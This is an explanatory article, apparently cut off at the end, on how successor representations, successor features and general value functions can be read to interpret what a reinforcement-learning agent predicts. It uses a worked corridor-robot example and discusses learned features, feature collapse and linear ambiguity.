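# Successor representations and general value functions as a way to see what a reinforcement-learning agent predicts

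## Values, successor representations and general value functions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Many agents estimate how much reward they will receive in the future. This estimate, called the value, is a single number that doesn't show where the reward will come from. For example, a robot that often reaches its charging dock but sometimes falls down the stairs can have the same value as one that docks less often but never goes near the stairs.

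The successor representation and the general value function give more detailed predictions. A successor representation predicts how often the agent will visit each state of its world. A general value function predicts the long-run total of any signal an engineer names, such as the fuel a vehicle burns or the number of times a robot bumps into a wall. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced the successor representation to help an agent apply what it learns about one state to other states where it is relevant. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, introduced general value functions as a format for a robot's knowledge of its surroundings. Although neither was created to explain agents, both produce numbers about named things, which a person can read, compare with what happens later, and study to find out what part they play in the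 agent's choices.

### Rewards, policies and values

Researchers usually model the agent's world as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a next state s′. The Markov assumption is that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action. The agent's policy, π, is its rule for choosing an action in each state. In each state, a policy can specify a single action or give a probability for each action.

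Later rewards usually count for less. The agent's return is the reward now, plus γ times the next reward, plus γ² times the one after that, and so on, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 8 that arrives in two steps adds 2 to the return. Sutton and colleagues point out that discounting can also be read as a probability of 1 − γ, at every step, that the process stops and gives no further reward. This reading is useful because it turns some discounted sums into probabilities.

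The value of a state, V(s), is the average return the agent would collect if it started in s and followed its policy. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the average return if it started in s, took action a, and then followed its policy. Agents that work with values usually take the available action with the highest Q-value. Doing so changes the policy, usually for the better, and the agent then has to estimate the new policy's Q-values.

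An agent could estimate a value by finishing many runs and averaging the returns. Temporal-difference learning avoids the wait. It rests on the Bellman equation, by which the value of a state equals the reward there plus γ times the average value of the next state. After each step, then, the agent has a fresher figure for V(s), namely r + γV(s′), and it moves the old estimate a little way towards it:

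V(s) ← V(s) + α (r + γV(s′) − V(s))

The step size α sets how far the estimate moves, and the difference in the brackets is the temporal-difference error. The agent needs only the steps it takes to make this update, not any of the world's probabilities. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (Machado, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) describes Q-learning as the best-known algorithm of this kind. Q-learning applies the same rule to Q-values but replaces V(s′) with the highest Q-value of the next state, so the estimates move towards the values of the best possible policy.

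### Counting future visits

For a given policy, the successor representation (SR) has one number for each pair of states. The number M(s, j) is the average discounted count of visits to j when the agent starts in s. A visit at the start counts as 1, a visit one step later as γ, a visit two steps later as γ², and so on.

The whole table has a closed form. Let P be the matrix of one-step probabilities under the policy, so that P(s, s′) is the chance that an agent in s will be in s′ one step later. The matrix power Pᵗ then holds the chances after t steps, and adding these up with their discounts gives

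M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹

where the identity matrix I accounts for the visit that the agent is making at this moment. The connection with value takes one more line. If r lists the reward in each state, the Bellman equation for all states at once is V = r + γPV. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP)⁻¹r, or

V = Mr

For each state, multiply the discounted visits by the reward per visit; the products add up to the value with nothing left over.

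An agent can learn M in the same way as it learns V. Machado and colleagues give the rule as

M(s, j) ← M(s, j) + α (1(s = j) + γM(s′, j) − M(s, j))

for every state j, where 1(s = j) equals 1 if the agent is in j at that moment and 0 otherwise. This is the rule for values with a visit marker in the place of the reward. A single step of experience now produces a whole row of errors, one for each state, where value learning produces one.

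Dayan arrived at the idea by working on generalisation. An agent should apply what it learns about one state to similar states, and he proposed that states are similar to the degree that their successors are. Machado and colleagues give the example of two points on either side of a wall. The points are close together on the map, but the agent needs a long detour to get from one to the other, so their rows in M differ. In this tradition, a row of M describes a state and serves as input for further learning. The same row is also a list of predictions, which is how someone inspecting an agent reads it.

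*Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) places the SR between a world model and a plain value. A world model estimates how likely each next state is, given the present state and action. With enough computing time, an agent can use it to work out almost anything about its future by simulation. A plain value is available immediately but serves only one purpose. The SR stores predictions of how often the agent will be in each state, so the agent can look these up without simulation. Because the SR adds up visits over time, it doesn't show the individual steps, although inverting the full, exact matrix recovers P.

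### A robot in a corridor

A robot is in a corridor, C. At each step it stays in the corridor with probability 0.4, reaches its charging dock, D, with probability 0.4, and falls down the stairs, S, with probability 0.2. Docking and falling both end the episode. The reward is 0 for staying in the corridor, 8 for docking and −8 for falling. The discount factor is 0.5.

Because D and S end the episode, nothing follows them, and their rows in P contain only zeros; Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado (2025), in *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, use the same convention. The corridor row of M is then easy to work out by hand. The robot is in the corridor now, which counts 1. It is still there a step later with probability 0.4, which after discounting counts 0.2, then 0.04, and so on, for a total of 1.25. Each of these corridor visits leads to the dock one step later with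 probability 0.4, so the entry for the dock is 1.25 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.25. For the stairs it is 1.25 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.125. So

M(C, ·) = (1.25, 0.25, 0.125)

V(C) = 1.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 8 + 0.125 × (−8) = 1

A second robot in the same corridor also stays with probability 0.4, but it docks with probability 0.2 and switches itself off with probability 0.4, which ends the episode with no reward. It never reaches the stairs, and its value is also 1.

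| State | Reward | Discounted visits, first robot | Contribution to value | Discounted visits, second robot | Contribution to value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Dock | +8 | 0.25 | +2 | 0.125 | +1 |
| Stairs | −8 | 0.125 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Value of the corridor | | | 1 | | 1 |

Nobody could tell these robots apart by their values, and yet most owners would want to know which of the two they had bought.

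Suppose the owner raises the penalty for the stairs from 8 to 20. The visits don't change, so the first robot's value becomes 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 without any new learning, while the second robot's value remains 1. A robot that had stored only the number 1 would have to learn the new penalty by incurring it. Carvalho and colleagues stress that the SR has this advantage when rewards change, but not when the world's transitions change. If the owner leaves the penalty alone but puts a gate across the stairs, so that the first robot now stays with probability 0.6 and docks with probability 0.4, its row becomes about (1.43, 0.29, 0). Every entry changes, including the two that aren't for the stairs, and the robot must learn them again from experience.

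A zero in an SR learned from experience can mean that the agent never goes to a state, or that it has not been there yet. Suppose the robot starts with a corridor row of zeros, a step size of 0.1 and correct rows for the two end states. It stays in the corridor once, and the row becomes (0.1, 0, 0). Then it docks, and the row becomes (0.19, 0.05, 0). The entry for the stairs stays zero until the robot first falls, however many times it docks before that.

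The robot falls down the stairs in one episode out of three, because each step takes it out of the corridor with probability 0.6, including a 0.2 probability of reaching the stairs. The SR entry is only 0.125 because later falls count for less. It equals the chance that the robot falls before a coin, tossed ahead of every move, comes up tails and ends the run.

The entries of an SR also depend on conventions. Carvalho and colleagues start counting visits at the next step, which makes their matrix P(I − γP)⁻¹. For the first robot, that gives a corridor row of (0.5, 0.5, 0.25) and a value of 2. A program that represents the dock as a state leading back to itself forever counts a docked robot again at every step, which doubles the dock's entry from 0.25 to 0.5. The robot behaves the same under any of these conventions, but SR entries from different code bases can be compared only after checking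 when each code base starts counting and how it treats the end of an episode.

### From states to features

A corridor with three outcomes fits in a table. The possible images from a robot's camera do not, and an SR with a column for each of them is out of the question. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore replaced states by features, φ, which are measurable properties of a step: whether the robot has docked, say, or how far it has driven. The successor features ψ(s, a) are the expected discounted sums of these properties when the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, r = φ·w, then

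Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·w

We can prove this by writing out the return as φ·w for this step, plus γ times φ·w for the next, and so on. The weights w are the same in every term, so they factor out of the sum and leave ψ.

The corridor needs only two features, one for the dock and one for the stairs, with weights of 8 and −8. Barreto and colleagues note that an agent never needs more features than there are transitions with a nonzero reward. To get Q-values, we can suppose that the robot chooses between staying, docking and driving to the stairs, and that its policy picks them with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Docking gives ψ = (0.5, 0) and a Q-value of 4. Driving to the stairs gives ψ = (0, 0.5) and a Q-value of −4. Staying leaves the robot where it was, one step later, which gives ψ = (0.125, 0.0625) and a Q-value of 0.5. The average of the three Q-values, weighted by the policy, is 1, which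 is the value of the robot's current state.

The SR is the special case of successor features in which each state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. Like the SR, successor features separate what will happen, given by ψ, from how much it matters, given by w. Barreto and colleagues give two examples in which only w changes: an animal that wants food at one time and water at another, and a factory whose production line stays the same while the prices of its goods change.

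The condition r = φ·w can always be met exactly, as Barreto and colleagues point out, because one of the features can be the reward itself. That feature then has a weight of 1 and its successor feature is the Q-value, so the decomposition does not break the Q-value into smaller parts. A correct sum is therefore no evidence that its parts are informative. Whether they are depends on which features the designer picked or, if a neural network learned the features, on whether anyone can tell what they represent.

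### General value functions

Sutton and colleagues extended value functions from rewards to any signal. The definition of a value does not require the summed signal to be a reward, and the same learning methods work either way. A value function for an arbitrary signal, policy and horizon is called a general value function (GVF), and the signal is called its cumulant.

A GVF is the answer to a question that consists of a cumulant, a policy and a continuation function γ(s), which is the probability that the sum continues after the agent arrives in state s. An ordinary discount factor is a continuation function with the same value in every state. Sutton and colleagues add a terminal reward, which enters the sum once, when the sum ends. Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020), in *What's a good prediction?*, use only the cumulant, the policy and the discount.

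The freedom to vary the horizon is useful for predicting durations and probabilities. *Horde* gives the example of predicting how many more moves a game will last, with a cumulant of 1 on every move and a terminal reward of 0. It also describes a racing driver whose spouse may care about when the driver gets home for dinner. The race ends at the finish line, but a continuation function that drops to 0 at the front door extends the prediction until the driver is home. In the corridor, suppose the continuation is 1 in C and 0 in D and S. A cumulant of 1 for every step then yields the average number of steps until the episode ends, about 1.67. A cumulant of 0 with a terminal reward of 1 on the stairs yields the true chance of a fall, one in three. An owner who worries about the stairs probably wants this last number, which the SR, with its fixed discount, does not contain in that form.

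Machado and colleagues observe that the SR is a collection of GVFs with state visits as cumulants. There is one GVF for each state. The GVF for the stairs, for example, uses the robot's own policy, a constant continuation of 0.5 and a cumulant that is 1 on the stairs and 0 elsewhere. Its value in the corridor is 0.125, counting from the present step. Carvalho and colleagues present values, SRs and successor features side by side, and the learning rules for the three differ only in the cumulant.

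The other half of a GVF is the answer, which is everything that affects the accuracy of the estimate but not the quantity being estimated. Sutton and colleagues include the features the learner uses to describe its situation, the policy the agent actually follows while it gathers experience, and the decay rate of the eligibility traces, a fading record of recent situations that lets one error correct several earlier predictions. Kearney and colleagues include the step size. Two GVFs with the same question can therefore give different numbers, in which case at least one is wrong, though both could be right if their questions differed.

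A GVF can be about a policy other than the one the agent follows. Horde, the system that Sutton and colleagues' paper is named after, is a large set of small learners on a mobile robot. Each learner has its own GVF, and all of them learn at the same time from whatever the robot does. One might predict whether the light sensor would give a high reading at the end of a wall if the robot followed the wall that far. The robot seldom goes that far, but it often follows a wall for a few steps, and off-policy methods, which learn about one policy from the experience of another, can use those steps.

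A cumulant can also be the output of another GVF. Kearney and colleagues describe an agent that first learns to predict whether it would touch something if it reached out. It then uses that prediction as the cumulant for a second one, which predicts whether there would be something to touch if the agent turned left. The agent can thus build something like a sense of the space around it from a single touch sensor. Each added layer can also introduce error, and it moves the prediction further from any reading that a person could check directly.

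### Every component belongs to a policy

SR entries, successor features and GVFs are all defined for a particular policy, which is their most awkward property for someone reading them. Suppose again that the first robot can choose its moves, and it starts to act on its Q-values. Docking has the highest Q-value, so the robot now always docks. Its true SR row for the corridor becomes (1, 0.5, 0), and the corridor's value becomes 4. If the robot has not updated its SR, the stored row still has 0.125 in the column for the stairs, which is correct for the old policy but not the new one.

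This happens throughout learning, since each improvement to the policy makes the stored predictions somewhat out of date. The figure of −0.5 is also only the value of the old policy under the new penalty. A robot that takes the penalty into account will drive differently, and then neither the figure nor the visits used to compute it will apply. Carvalho and colleagues acknowledge this and regard the recomputed value as a good first guess, which the agent has to refine as its policy adapts.

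Yu and Lengyel (2026) focus on this problem in *Hierarchical Successor Representation for Robust Transfer*. They trained agents to reach a goal in a maze of four rooms, then moved the goal and trained the agents again. The agents' SRs changed, although the maze was the same. Yu and Lengyel propose an SR over longer courses of action, reasoning that an agent with a new goal may take different single steps but will still go through the same doors. Over 20 runs of each kind, this version still changed, but significantly less than the ordinary SR. Carvalho and colleagues describe a different approach, in which one neural network learns the successor features of many policies and receives a description of the policy as an extra input. An engineer can then request the successor features for the current policy, though their accuracy depends on how well the network generalises from the policies in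 its training.

A GVF can have the opposite problem. If its designer fixes the policy in the question, the prediction does not become stale when the agent's behaviour changes, but it may never have been about the agent's behaviour. For example, a GVF for the policy "always dock" correctly predicts no falls, even though the first robot, following its original policy, falls down the stairs in one episode out of three. A component without a stated policy is hardly a prediction, because there is no way to say what would make it true.

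### Accurate, used, and rightly named

Suppose the policy is settled and an engineer sees the number 0.125 next to the word "stairs" on a screen. Before relying on this prediction, the engineer needs separate evidence about whether it is accurate, whether the robot uses it, and whether the label correctly describes what is being predicted.

An estimate is accurate to the degree that it matches the quantity in its mathematical definition, and Sutton and colleagues saw this clear standard as a main attraction of the format. To check the estimate for the stairs, one can take records of the robot following the same policy, discount each fall by the number of steps before it, and compare the average with 0.125.

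A perfect match would not show whether the robot uses the prediction. The equation V = Mr holds for every policy, even if the robot has never computed M. The engineer may have trained the stairs predictor on the same sensor readings as the robot's controller without feeding its output back to the controller, in which case deleting it would not change how the robot drives. Or the robot may compute its Q-values as ψ·w and act on them, in which case changing the prediction changes the Q-values and possibly the robot's next move. The screen looks the same in both cases. Even within a working system, accuracy is a poor guide to what a prediction contributes. Kearney and colleagues show that, of two predictions, the one with the lower measured error can be less useful for what the agent has to learn next.

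Whether the label is accurate depends on what the cumulant responds to. Few robots have a sensor for stairs. A robot is more likely to have a sensor on its underside that detects when there is no floor below, which also happens whenever someone picks the robot up. If people pick it up often, the robot can predict the signal accurately, use that prediction in every decision, and avoid a crowded hallway because of it, while the engineer reads on the screen that it is avoiding the stairs.

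## Choosing what each component predicts

To predict stairs, an engineer needs a signal that the robot can record at every step and that responds to stairs and little else. Engineers can choose these signals, called cumulants, by hand or let a training procedure choose them. Hand-picked cumulants are easy to label but may miss part of the reward. Learned features usually cover more rewards, but nobody knows in advance what each one represents.

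### Signals that people name

Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, give a general recipe for choosing cumulants by hand. They used it for an agent that computes its Q-values from the resulting predictions. The designer starts from the variables that describe the state and the variables that determine the reward. A variable with a few discrete values gets an indicator for each value, which is a cumulant equal to 1 when the variable has that value and 0 otherwise. For a continuous variable, the designer can use an indicator for each of a few meaningful regions, or use the change in the variable from one step to the next. The designer also adds indicators for the ways an episode can end.

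| Cumulant | Example | What the GVF predicts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator for a region | Pole at a safe angle | Discounted number of steps in the region | Where in the region the variable is |
| Change in a variable | Damage to a base | Discounted future change | Movements that cancel out |
| End-of-episode condition | Rocket has landed safely | Discounted chance of that ending | What happened on the way |

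The examples come from the three environments in which Lin and colleagues tested the recipe. In Cart Pole, where a cart must keep a pole upright, they divided the values of four variables into regions by how safe they are, using two indicators for each variable. Lunar Lander, a simulated rocket landing, has no such natural regions for speed or distance, so they relied mainly on changes. Tug of War is a strategy game they built inside StarCraft 2. Of its 17 cumulants, 12 measure the damage that each of three unit types does to each of four bases, four indicate which base is weakest at the end, and one indicates whether the game lasts its full 40 waves.

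The discount affects how these predictions read. An indicator's prediction can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. A prediction of 30 then means that the agent will spend 30% of its time in the region, with the near future counting for more. For the change in a variable x, regrouping the terms of the sum gives

Σ γᵗ (xₜ₊₁ − xₜ) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ xₜ₊₁ − x₀

if x keeps its last value after the episode ends. The right-hand side is a weighted average of the variable's future values minus its present value. A rocket that is level and will stay level therefore has a predicted change in tilt of 0, and so does a rocket that is tilted by 30 degrees and will stay that way. An indicator for dangerous tilt would tell them apart.

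A smaller set of cumulants can work better than a larger one. Lin and colleagues also trained a Tug of War agent with 131 cumulants, which recorded damage between every combination of units. The agent with 17 cumulants learned more stably and eventually won nearly all its games.

Lin and colleagues defend hand-made features against some researchers' objection that deep-learning systems are supposed to find their own. Without meaningful features, they argue, an explanation can only highlight parts of the input image, which the viewer must then interpret. They say experts in many applications already have suitable features or can supply them with reasonable effort. This is convincing for a simulator, which gives the rocket's exact tilt. A robot with a camera would need a detector for each named feature, and any detector errors would make the labels wrong.

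### Rewards that the features miss

The equation Q = ψ·w holds only if the reward is a weighted sum of the features. Suppose a robot's only feature is its speed, and the reward is 1 at speed 1, and 0 at speeds 0 and 2. One robot always drives at speed 1. Another picks speed 0 or 2 with equal probability at every step. With γ = 0.5, the expected discounted sum of speed is 2 for both, but the first robot's value is 2 and the second's is 0, so no weight on speed can produce both values.

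Using a separate indicator feature for each of the three speeds solves the problem. The first robot's successor features become (0, 2, 0) and the second's (1, 0, 1), and the weights (0, 1, 0) give the right values. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda (2021), in *Successor Feature Representations*, show that any task with discrete features can be made linear in a similar way. For continuous features, they replace the expected sum of each feature with a function ξ, which gives the distribution of discounted future visits over the possible feature values. For any reward function R(φ), the Q-value is then the integral of R(φ)ξ(s, a, φ) over φ. This keeps information that a sum loses, but the agent must learn a distribution for each state and action.

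Reinke and Alameda-Pineda cite a bound, proved by Barreto and colleagues, on how much Q-value an agent can lose by reusing old policies on new rewards. The loss is at most 2/(1 − γ) times a sum of errors, one of which is the largest gap between the true reward and its best linear fit. With γ = 0.99 the factor is 200, so the bound allows a loss of up to 20 from a gap of 0.1, though the actual loss can be far smaller. The gap can be large when the reward peaks at one preferred feature value and falls off on both sides. In Reinke and Alameda-Pineda's experiments with strongly non-linear rewards, ordinary successor features earned less than half the return of the method based on ξ. An engineer can check for this problem before training by regressing recorded rewards on the features and inspecting the steps with the largest residuals.

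Narrower indicators fit a reward more closely, but in a continuous space they can't shrink to points. Ollivier (2025) explains in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* that if the reward is 1 at a single point and 0 elsewhere, an agent with some randomness in its actions usually has zero probability of reaching that exact point. Every Q-value is then 0, so the Q-values don't help the agent choose an action. Gridworlds don't have this problem because the agent has a positive probability of visiting a single cell. Agarwal, Sikchi and colleagues (2024) use single-cell rewards as gridworld goals in *Proto Successor Measure*.

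Ollivier's remedy for continuous spaces is to put the reward on a small ball around the point and divide it by the share of the training data inside the ball. As the ball shrinks, the prediction approaches a non-zero number. Multiplied by 1 − γ, this number is the ratio of the agent's discounted future visits near the point to the share of the data there, rather than a count of visits. A 3 means the agent will be near the point three times as often as the data were. The number therefore depends on how the engineer collected the data, even if the agent's behaviour stays the same. For a component that people will read, an indicator for a region of fixed size, such as the top metre of the stairs, is easier to understand.

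### Features learned from the agent's movements

Learned features are attractive when the robot has only camera images or when nobody knows which rewards will matter later. Spectral methods find functions of the state that change as little as possible from one step to the next under some reference policy, often a random walk. The functions must also be uncorrelated, or they would all be the same. The solutions are eigenvectors of the Laplacian, which is I − P for a random walk whose transitions are as likely in one direction as in the other. In a building, the first eigenvector might rise gradually from one end to the other, and later ones would rise and fall more often.

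A set of k spectral features captures the broad variations in value and misses the finer ones. According to *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the reward that produces the largest error is approximately the first eigenvector left out of the set. With S states, a reward in a single state, such as the dock, can produce up to (S − k)/S of that error, or 80% for 100 states and 20 features.

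*Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) introduced forward-backward representations, which predict visits more directly. They consist of two networks, F and B. F receives a state, an action and a code z for the policy, while B receives a possible future state and action. Training adjusts both networks until F·B matches how often the agent will be in that future state and take that action, relative to how often that pair appears in the data. To handle a new reward, the agent averages B times the reward over the data, uses the result as its code z, and takes the action with the highest F·z. According to *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an advantage of this method is that it needs no separate objective for the base features, because it tracks states instead of features.

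The title of the 2021 paper describes one representation for all rewards. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) show that in a world with finitely many states and actions, F and B can be exact only if they have at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. With fewer dimensions, there are always some rewards for which the error in the optimal Q-values is arbitrarily large. A bigger network with the same number of outputs doesn't help. An engineer who relies on a compressed representation should therefore test it on the particular rewards that matter, because it can perform well on average and still have a very large error on one of them.

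Zheng and colleagues also found that training is difficult because the policy and the correct F depend on each other, so changing one changes what the other should be. Their version learns F and B for the fixed policy that collected the data. In small test problems its errors were 100,000 times smaller, and across ten control tasks its average performance on new rewards was 24% higher. Every prediction also belongs to one known policy, which helps a reader interpret it.

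Agarwal and colleagues use features that aren't tied to a policy. They prove that the visit predictions of every possible policy are weighted sums of the same basis functions plus a fixed offset, so only the weights depend on the policy. On four sets of simulated control tasks, with 128 dimensions for every method, their method had a higher average return than both spectral and forward-backward features. The basis functions are hard to interpret because only certain combinations of them describe something an agent could do. In the paper's example with two states and two actions, they contain negative entries, which can't be visit counts for any policy.

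Another method, contrastive successor features, starts from a collection of skills, each represented by a direction z in feature space. A network φ turns observations into features, and it is trained so that the features of two consecutive observations, o and o′, can be used to guess which skill the agent was following. The agent receives the reward (φ(o′) − φ(o))·z, so it learns to change the features in the direction of the skill it is following.

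### Questions chosen for their usefulness

A training procedure can also search for whole GVF questions. In *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks*, Veeriah, Hessel and colleagues (2019) trained one network to produce cumulants, and in some experiments discounts, and another to predict the cumulants' discounted sums while learning the main task. Learning these predictions shapes the features that the agent also uses to choose its actions. After several ordinary updates, the procedure measures the agent's performance on the main task, calculates how a small change to the questions would have affected it, and adjusts the questions to improve it. The gradient used for this adjustment is called a meta-gradient because it is calculated through the agent's learning updates.

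The method finds useful questions. In two gridworlds, an agent whose features came only from answering them learned the best possible policy. In three Atari games, such agents did about as well as a strong standard agent, although they took longer to learn. Agents whose features came only from hand-designed prediction tasks learned almost nothing. Veeriah and colleagues then combined the discovered questions with ordinary training. On the ten games where one hand-designed task had helped most, this brought large gains in six, small gains in two and losses in two.

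The procedure evaluates a question only by the main-task loss, so it will keep a cumulant that responds to an arbitrary mixture of pixels if that cumulant lowers the loss. Each cumulant is also a function of future observations, and its parameters keep changing, so a label that fits it halfway through training may not fit it at the end. *Discovering Object-Centric Generalized Value Functions From Pixels* (2023) narrows the search by first dividing the image into slots, each meant to hold one object, and producing one cumulant from each slot. If the division works, a person can find out which object a cumulant is about, but may still not know whether it measures the object's position, its speed or something else.

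A feature can serve any of these reasonable aims (smoothness, visit prediction, recognisable skills or faster learning) without corresponding to anything a person would recognise. None of these methods includes a term in its loss for whether a feature is meaningful to people.

### Features that collapse

When a network learns the features together with their successor features, there is a simple way for it to be right about nothing. The usual loss compares two sides of a Bellman equation:

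L = ½ ‖φ(s′) + γψ(s′) − ψ(s)‖²

Chua, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* that this loss is zero if φ = c₁ and ψ = c₂ for every state, where c₁ and c₂ are constants and c₁ = (1 − γ)c₂. With γ = 0.5, for example, a network that outputs φ = 1 and ψ = 2 for every image has no error on any step that doesn't end the episode. Its predictions are accurate but identical for the dock and the stairs. Hand-picked cumulants can't collapse in this way because they come from recorded signals that the network can't change.

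Chua and colleagues observed the collapse in a two-room gridworld. During training, the average similarity between pairs of successor features approached its maximum of 1, and the agent performed poorly. Earlier remedies required the network to reconstruct its input image, keep its features uncorrelated, or go through a separate pretraining phase. These prevent collapse, but Chua and colleagues found that reconstruction and decorrelation can slow learning of the task.

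Their own remedy replaces the loss above with two others. The first trains the weights w so that φ·w predicts the reward, while holding the features φ fixed. The second trains ψ and φ by moving the Q-value, ψ·w, towards the reward plus γ times the best Q-value in the next state. Rewards and Q-values differ from state to state, so a constant output no longer minimises the loss. In 2D and 3D mazes and in simulated robot control, agents that learned from pixels in this way matched or outperformed the alternatives.

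Chua and colleagues argue that features that minimise these two losses also minimise the ordinary one. With a single fixed w, however, the Q-value loss depends on ψ only through the product ψ·w. In the corridor, the robot's successor features are 0.25 for the dock and 0.125 for the stairs, with weights of 8 and −8. Adding 1 to both features gives (1.25, 1.125). These values are impossible, because the discounted count of an event that ends an episode can't exceed 1. But the Q-value is still 8 × 1.25 − 8 × 1.125 = 1, so the loss doesn't change. Training on several different rewards would rule out this particular error. Anyone who wants to interpret the components individually should also compare each one with its own recorded sum.

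### Why the axes are arbitrary

A more general ambiguity remains even if every component is exactly right. Take any invertible matrix A and replace the successor features ψ by Aψ and the weights w by A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse. Then

(Aψ)·(A⁻ᵀw) = ψᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀw = ψᵀw

so every value stays the same, for every state and action. The base features change from φ to Aφ, and by the same calculation every reward stays the same too. The new successor features are also correct, since they are the true discounted sums of the new base features. The agent behaves exactly as before.

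In the corridor, ψ(C) = (0.25, 0.125) and w = (8, −8). Let

A = [[1, 1], [1, −1]]

The new successor features are the sum and the difference of the old ones, (0.375, 0.125). For this matrix, A⁻ᵀ is half of A, so the new weights are (0, 8). The value is 0.375 × 0 + 0.125 × 8 = 1, as before.

The first new component predicts the discounted chance that the episode ends in docking or falling, and its weight is zero. The second predicts the discounted chance of docking minus that of falling, and its weight is 8. Someone who saw only these numbers would find no negative contribution and no sign that the robot could be penalized, because the penalty for the stairs now appears only as a minus sign inside an unlabelled cumulant.

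The mixing also affects experiments on the agent. With the original components, setting the dock prediction to zero leaves a value of −1, which is the stairs' contribution. With the new components, setting the second to zero leaves a value of 0, and setting the first to zero has no effect. If the owner then raises the penalty for the stairs from 8 to 20, the new weights change from (0, 8) to (−6, 14). The value correctly becomes −0.5, but both weights have changed even though only the stairs penalty did.

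Forward-backward representations have the same freedom, because multiplying F by A and B by A⁻ᵀ leaves F·B unchanged. The values that successor features produce depend only on which rewards the features can express as weighted sums, so Ollivier assumes in his proofs, without loss of generality, that the features are uncorrelated and of equal size. This assumption excludes most choices of A but still permits any rotation. The ambiguity disappears when a designer chooses the cumulants and trains each component on its own recorded signal, because a component for falls must then match the record of falls.

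### What a guarantee up to a linear map is worth

Learned features are less arbitrary under some conditions. Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that contrastive successor features recover the true state of the world up to a linear map. If s is the list of true state variables, such as positions and joint angles, and o is what the agent observes, then the features are φ(o) = As, where the matrix A is the same for every state.

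The proof rests on several assumptions about the skills and the world:

- There are enough skills, pointing in enough directions, to span the whole state space.
- Each step changes the state by the same distance, in a direction that clusters around the direction of the skill. Over all skills together, every direction of change is equally common.
- A change of state reveals which skill produced it.
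- The observation determines the state, so no two states look the same.
- The network scores skills by an inner product and reaches the best possible loss.

Reizinger and colleagues support the assumptions about directions with earlier measurements on trained agents. The assumptions don't hold for every robot. The corridor robot stays in place with probability 0.4, which violates the assumption that every step covers the same distance.

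To test the result, they trained agents in simulated bodies whose true state they could read, giving the features as many dimensions as the state. They then fitted a linear map from the features to the state and measured how much of the variation it explained. The fit was strong for three bodies whose state variables the network received directly. For a four-legged body seen through a camera, the map still recovered the state well, but it recovered the change from one step to the next only moderately well. With too few skills, the agent explored less and the fit got worse. When the features had too few dimensions, a linear map could no longer recover the state, yet the agent could still do well on new tasks, so good task performance does not show that the features encode the state linearly.

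This guarantee is useful for a probe, a simple model trained to read a known quantity from a network's internal numbers. If φ = As and A is invertible, each state variable is a weighted sum of the features, and a linear probe can find the weights from labelled examples. In the corridor, a probe on the mixed components (0.375, 0.125) would learn to take half their difference and recover 0.125 for the stairs. It needs examples for which someone has already recorded the falls. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but someone must already know which variable to look for, because the theorem doesn't identify what any component represents.

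The theorem is also limited to the state variables themselves. The discounted sum of future φ is A times the discounted sum of future s, so a probe can recover the robot's average future position from it. That average doesn't determine how often the robot will be on the stairs, because two robots with the same average position can spend different amounts of time there, just as the two robots with the same average speed earned different rewards. A probe for the stairs would need features that respond to that region.

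### Choosing axes by what the agent can change

In *Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks*, Grimm, Higgins and colleagues (2019) propose resolving the linear ambiguity with disentangled features. Each feature represents an aspect of the world that can change independently, such as an object's horizontal position, vertical position or colour. If an agent can change colour without changing position, colour is a natural axis, but a mixture of colour and position is not, because a change in either affects it.

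Grimm and colleagues begin with an existing method that finds such features in images from free exploration. They divide each of the k features into m bins and use an indicator for each bin as a cumulant. The agent then learns one policy for reaching each bin, or km policies in all. They prove that the agent can combine these policies to achieve at least (m + 1)ᵏ goals, where the extra 1 accounts for goals that ignore a feature. With three features and five bins each, 15 policies are enough for at least 216 goals. The guarantee covers only goals for which the order of actions doesn't matter, so it applies to sorting objects by colour but not to cooking a meal.

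Binning the features helps a person understand the components as much as disentangling the features does. An indicator for "far left" is easy to understand once the reader knows that the feature is horizontal position. The bins also make some non-linear rewards linear, as the speed indicators did. Requiring each cumulant to indicate one bin of one feature rules out mixtures, such as a combination of "far left" and "red" that isn't an indicator for either.

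However, which features are independent depends on what the agent can do. For a robot that moves north, south, east or west, the independent axes are those of the compass, but for one that moves only diagonally in an open room, they would be the diagonals, which most people would find harder to read. Independence also doesn't separate every pair of events that people care about. In the corridor, docking and falling exclude each other, so the robot can't change one while keeping the other possible. They would have to be two bins of one feature, the place where the robot ends up. A person still has to look at the features and name them, although naming a feature is much easier when only one thing in the image changes with it.

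### Features that are best for the agent

The features that serve an agent best may not be the most informative for a person. Ollivier worked out which features lead to the highest expected return when nobody knows the reward in advance. He considered random rewards in every state, a single random goal, and rewards in a few random places. All three led to the same features, namely the rewards with the largest advantages relative to their size. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the policy's average action in the same state.

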